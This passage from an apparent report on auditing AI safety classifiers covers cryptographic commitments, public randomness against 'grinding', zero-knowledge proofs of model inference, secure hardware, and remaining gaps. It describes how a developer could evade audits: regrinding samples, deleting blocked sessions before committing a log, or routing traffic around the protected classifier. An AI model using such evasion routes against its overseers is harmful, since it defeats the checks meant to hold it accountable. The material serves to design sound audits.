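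If the developer chose the sample by deriving session numbers from the root, it could keep changing the random numbers in the tree to get a new root until the sample contained no misses. Cryptographers call this grinding. A sample of 5,000 allowed sessions has a 36% chance of containing no misses, so a developer that tried three roots would have a 74% chance of finding at least one such sample.

Public randomness prevents this. The developer publishes the root first. At a time announced in advance, a public service releases a random number that nobody could predict, and a fixed formula turns it into session numbers. Anyone can repeat the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) presents a method for proving random layers of a model. It reports tests of grinding with 200 trials per setting and separate controls with a public source of randomness, but its main timing tests ran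 without one.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking replies from commercial models, needs fewer samples when the randomness comes from outside the provider. The protocol checks 315 samples per reply when the provider derives its own random choices, enough to withstand 2⁶⁴ attempts at grinding, and 153 when it uses an outside seed. Part of this reduction comes from a weaker target, because the 153-sample version allows a higher chance of error and assumes far fewer attempts.

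### Proving which model made the decision

A commitment fixes the classifier and the log but doesn't show that the classifier produced the decisions in the log. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the classifier. The developer runs the committed classifier on a text and attaches a proof that the output follows from the classifier and the text. An outsider can check the proof without having the weights.

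Until recently this was impractical for large models. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that handles the same model at about 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), each proof is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so the proof takes much less computation than the model's total size suggests.

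*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for models with published weights, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. The system proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents, and handled up to 16,384 tokens at once.

| System | Largest model | Reported cost | Main limits | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 72–94 times the GPU time of ordinary processing | 1,024 tokens; integer version of the model | Help Net Security and Infobae |
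| Sable | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 32 billion | 41–50 times as long as ordinary processing for Qwen2.5 | Repeated proofs leak the weights; integer version | Solberg |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama-2, 70 billion | One run only | Proves a sample of layers | Lim and Yong |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion, for a full reply | 450 seconds of GPU time | Default settings can miss errors in just under half of the work | Song |

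Other companies make claims that are harder to check. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable accepts 16,000 tokens but labels its own benchmarks as alpha results. Infobae reports that Attestable processes 53 to 77 tokens a second and hasn't published its code.

Proving an audit sample looks affordable. If the invented developer's classifier cost as much to prove as Qwen2.5-32B, proving 6,000 sessions of 4,096 tokens would cost about $384. Proving all 10,000,000 sessions would cost about $640,000 a month and occupy about 350 graphics processors. The real cost might be lower, because Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller than the model they protect.

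The proof methods that require the least computation are ruled out because they can reveal a safety classifier's weights, which are a form of the confidential criteria. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs from Sable would reveal a closed model's weights, and an audit of 6,000 sessions a month would pass that total in its fourth month. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time to milliseconds, compared with the 388 seconds that zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, took on Llama-2-7B. It does this by committing to the whole calculation and revealing random parts of it, which include some of the model's weights.

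FlashProve hides the weights, but its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched this version at every position. This is less alarming than it sounds, because Solberg cites mismatches at only 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Even at the lower rate, if mismatches were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times.

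A classifier makes one decision about a session instead of choosing hundreds of words, so its results should differ from those of its whole-number version much less often. Most differences would be in sessions close to the threshold. If they affected 0.1% of the invented developer's biology sessions, 300 decisions in the log would have no valid proof. The developer could use the whole-number version in production, or use an approach like Song's, which checks the ordinary calculation within a tolerance for rounding.

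The proof also has to cover the right model. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next, though a provider could commit to one separately. Requiring proof that Fable wrote a reply would expose a hidden fallback to Opus, but it wouldn't explain why a classifier had blocked the previous question. A proof of the classifier's decision also wouldn't show that the surrounding software acted on it, and in Anthropic's human trial the software failed to do so.

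Checking is much simpler for a reviewer who already works on the developer's systems. They can confirm that the classifier matches the published commitment, run it again on the 6,000 sampled sessions and compare the decisions. To make this easier for long outputs, the developer could store fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. The fingerprints in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) take up only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, but whoever checks them must have the model's weights. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra work mainly when the developer won't let any reviewer use the classifier, or when readers don't trust the reviewer.

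Checking a FlashProve proof requires the question and the reply, so proofs for real sessions would have to stay with the auditor to keep those conversations private. For the public, the developer could instead prove a total, for example that 9,540 records in the committed log are marked as biology blocks. This only requires counting, so it should take far less computation than proving the work of a language model.

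### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the program. If the developer ran its classifier this way, the chip could sign each decision in the log when the classifier made it. The classifier would run in its normal form, and nobody would have to prove its calculations afterwards.

This adds much less computing overhead. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% when the processor handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one, so a busy service would lose little throughput.

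In exchange, readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. An attacker who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys, found a flaw in its firmware or extracted secrets by watching the chip's behaviour could forge the signatures or read the weights. Song adds that the method depends on particular processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. This trust seems reasonable for monthly error rates, because a developer could cheat more easily by keeping traffic away from the protected classifier than by breaking the chip.

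### Missing sessions and wrong labels

None of these methods proves that the log is complete. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't examine 133 million contractor chats. Because those chats never reached the classifiers, a commitment to the classifiers' log and a proof of every decision in it would both have been valid throughout the months this went on.

To help users detect deleted sessions, the developer could give each user a signed receipt containing the session's commitment. The user could then check that the session appears under the published root. Suppose the hypothetical developer deleted 954 blocked sessions, a tenth of the total, before committing to the log. If users checked one session in 500 at random, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of them would find a session missing. But receipts reveal a deletion only if users check them, and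 a product that bypasses the logging system might never issue one. Billing records and server counts offer a separate check on the total.

Cryptography also can't show that a label is right. The expert panel can commit to its labels before anyone reveals the safeguard's decisions, which proves that the panel didn't change them to suit the result. But this doesn't settle how the 2,000 disputed sessions should be labeled, so the hypothetical developer could attach equally valid proofs to false discovery rates of 94.3% and 73.4%.

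Outsiders can judge the panel's labels only by seeing some of the labeled questions. The developer could use the same public randomness to choose 50 blocked questions that the panel considered harmless, publish them with the users' permission, and let other biologists say whether they agree. Publishing these questions would reveal little to an attacker. The dangerous questions would have to stay private, so the public would still have to trust the panel on those.
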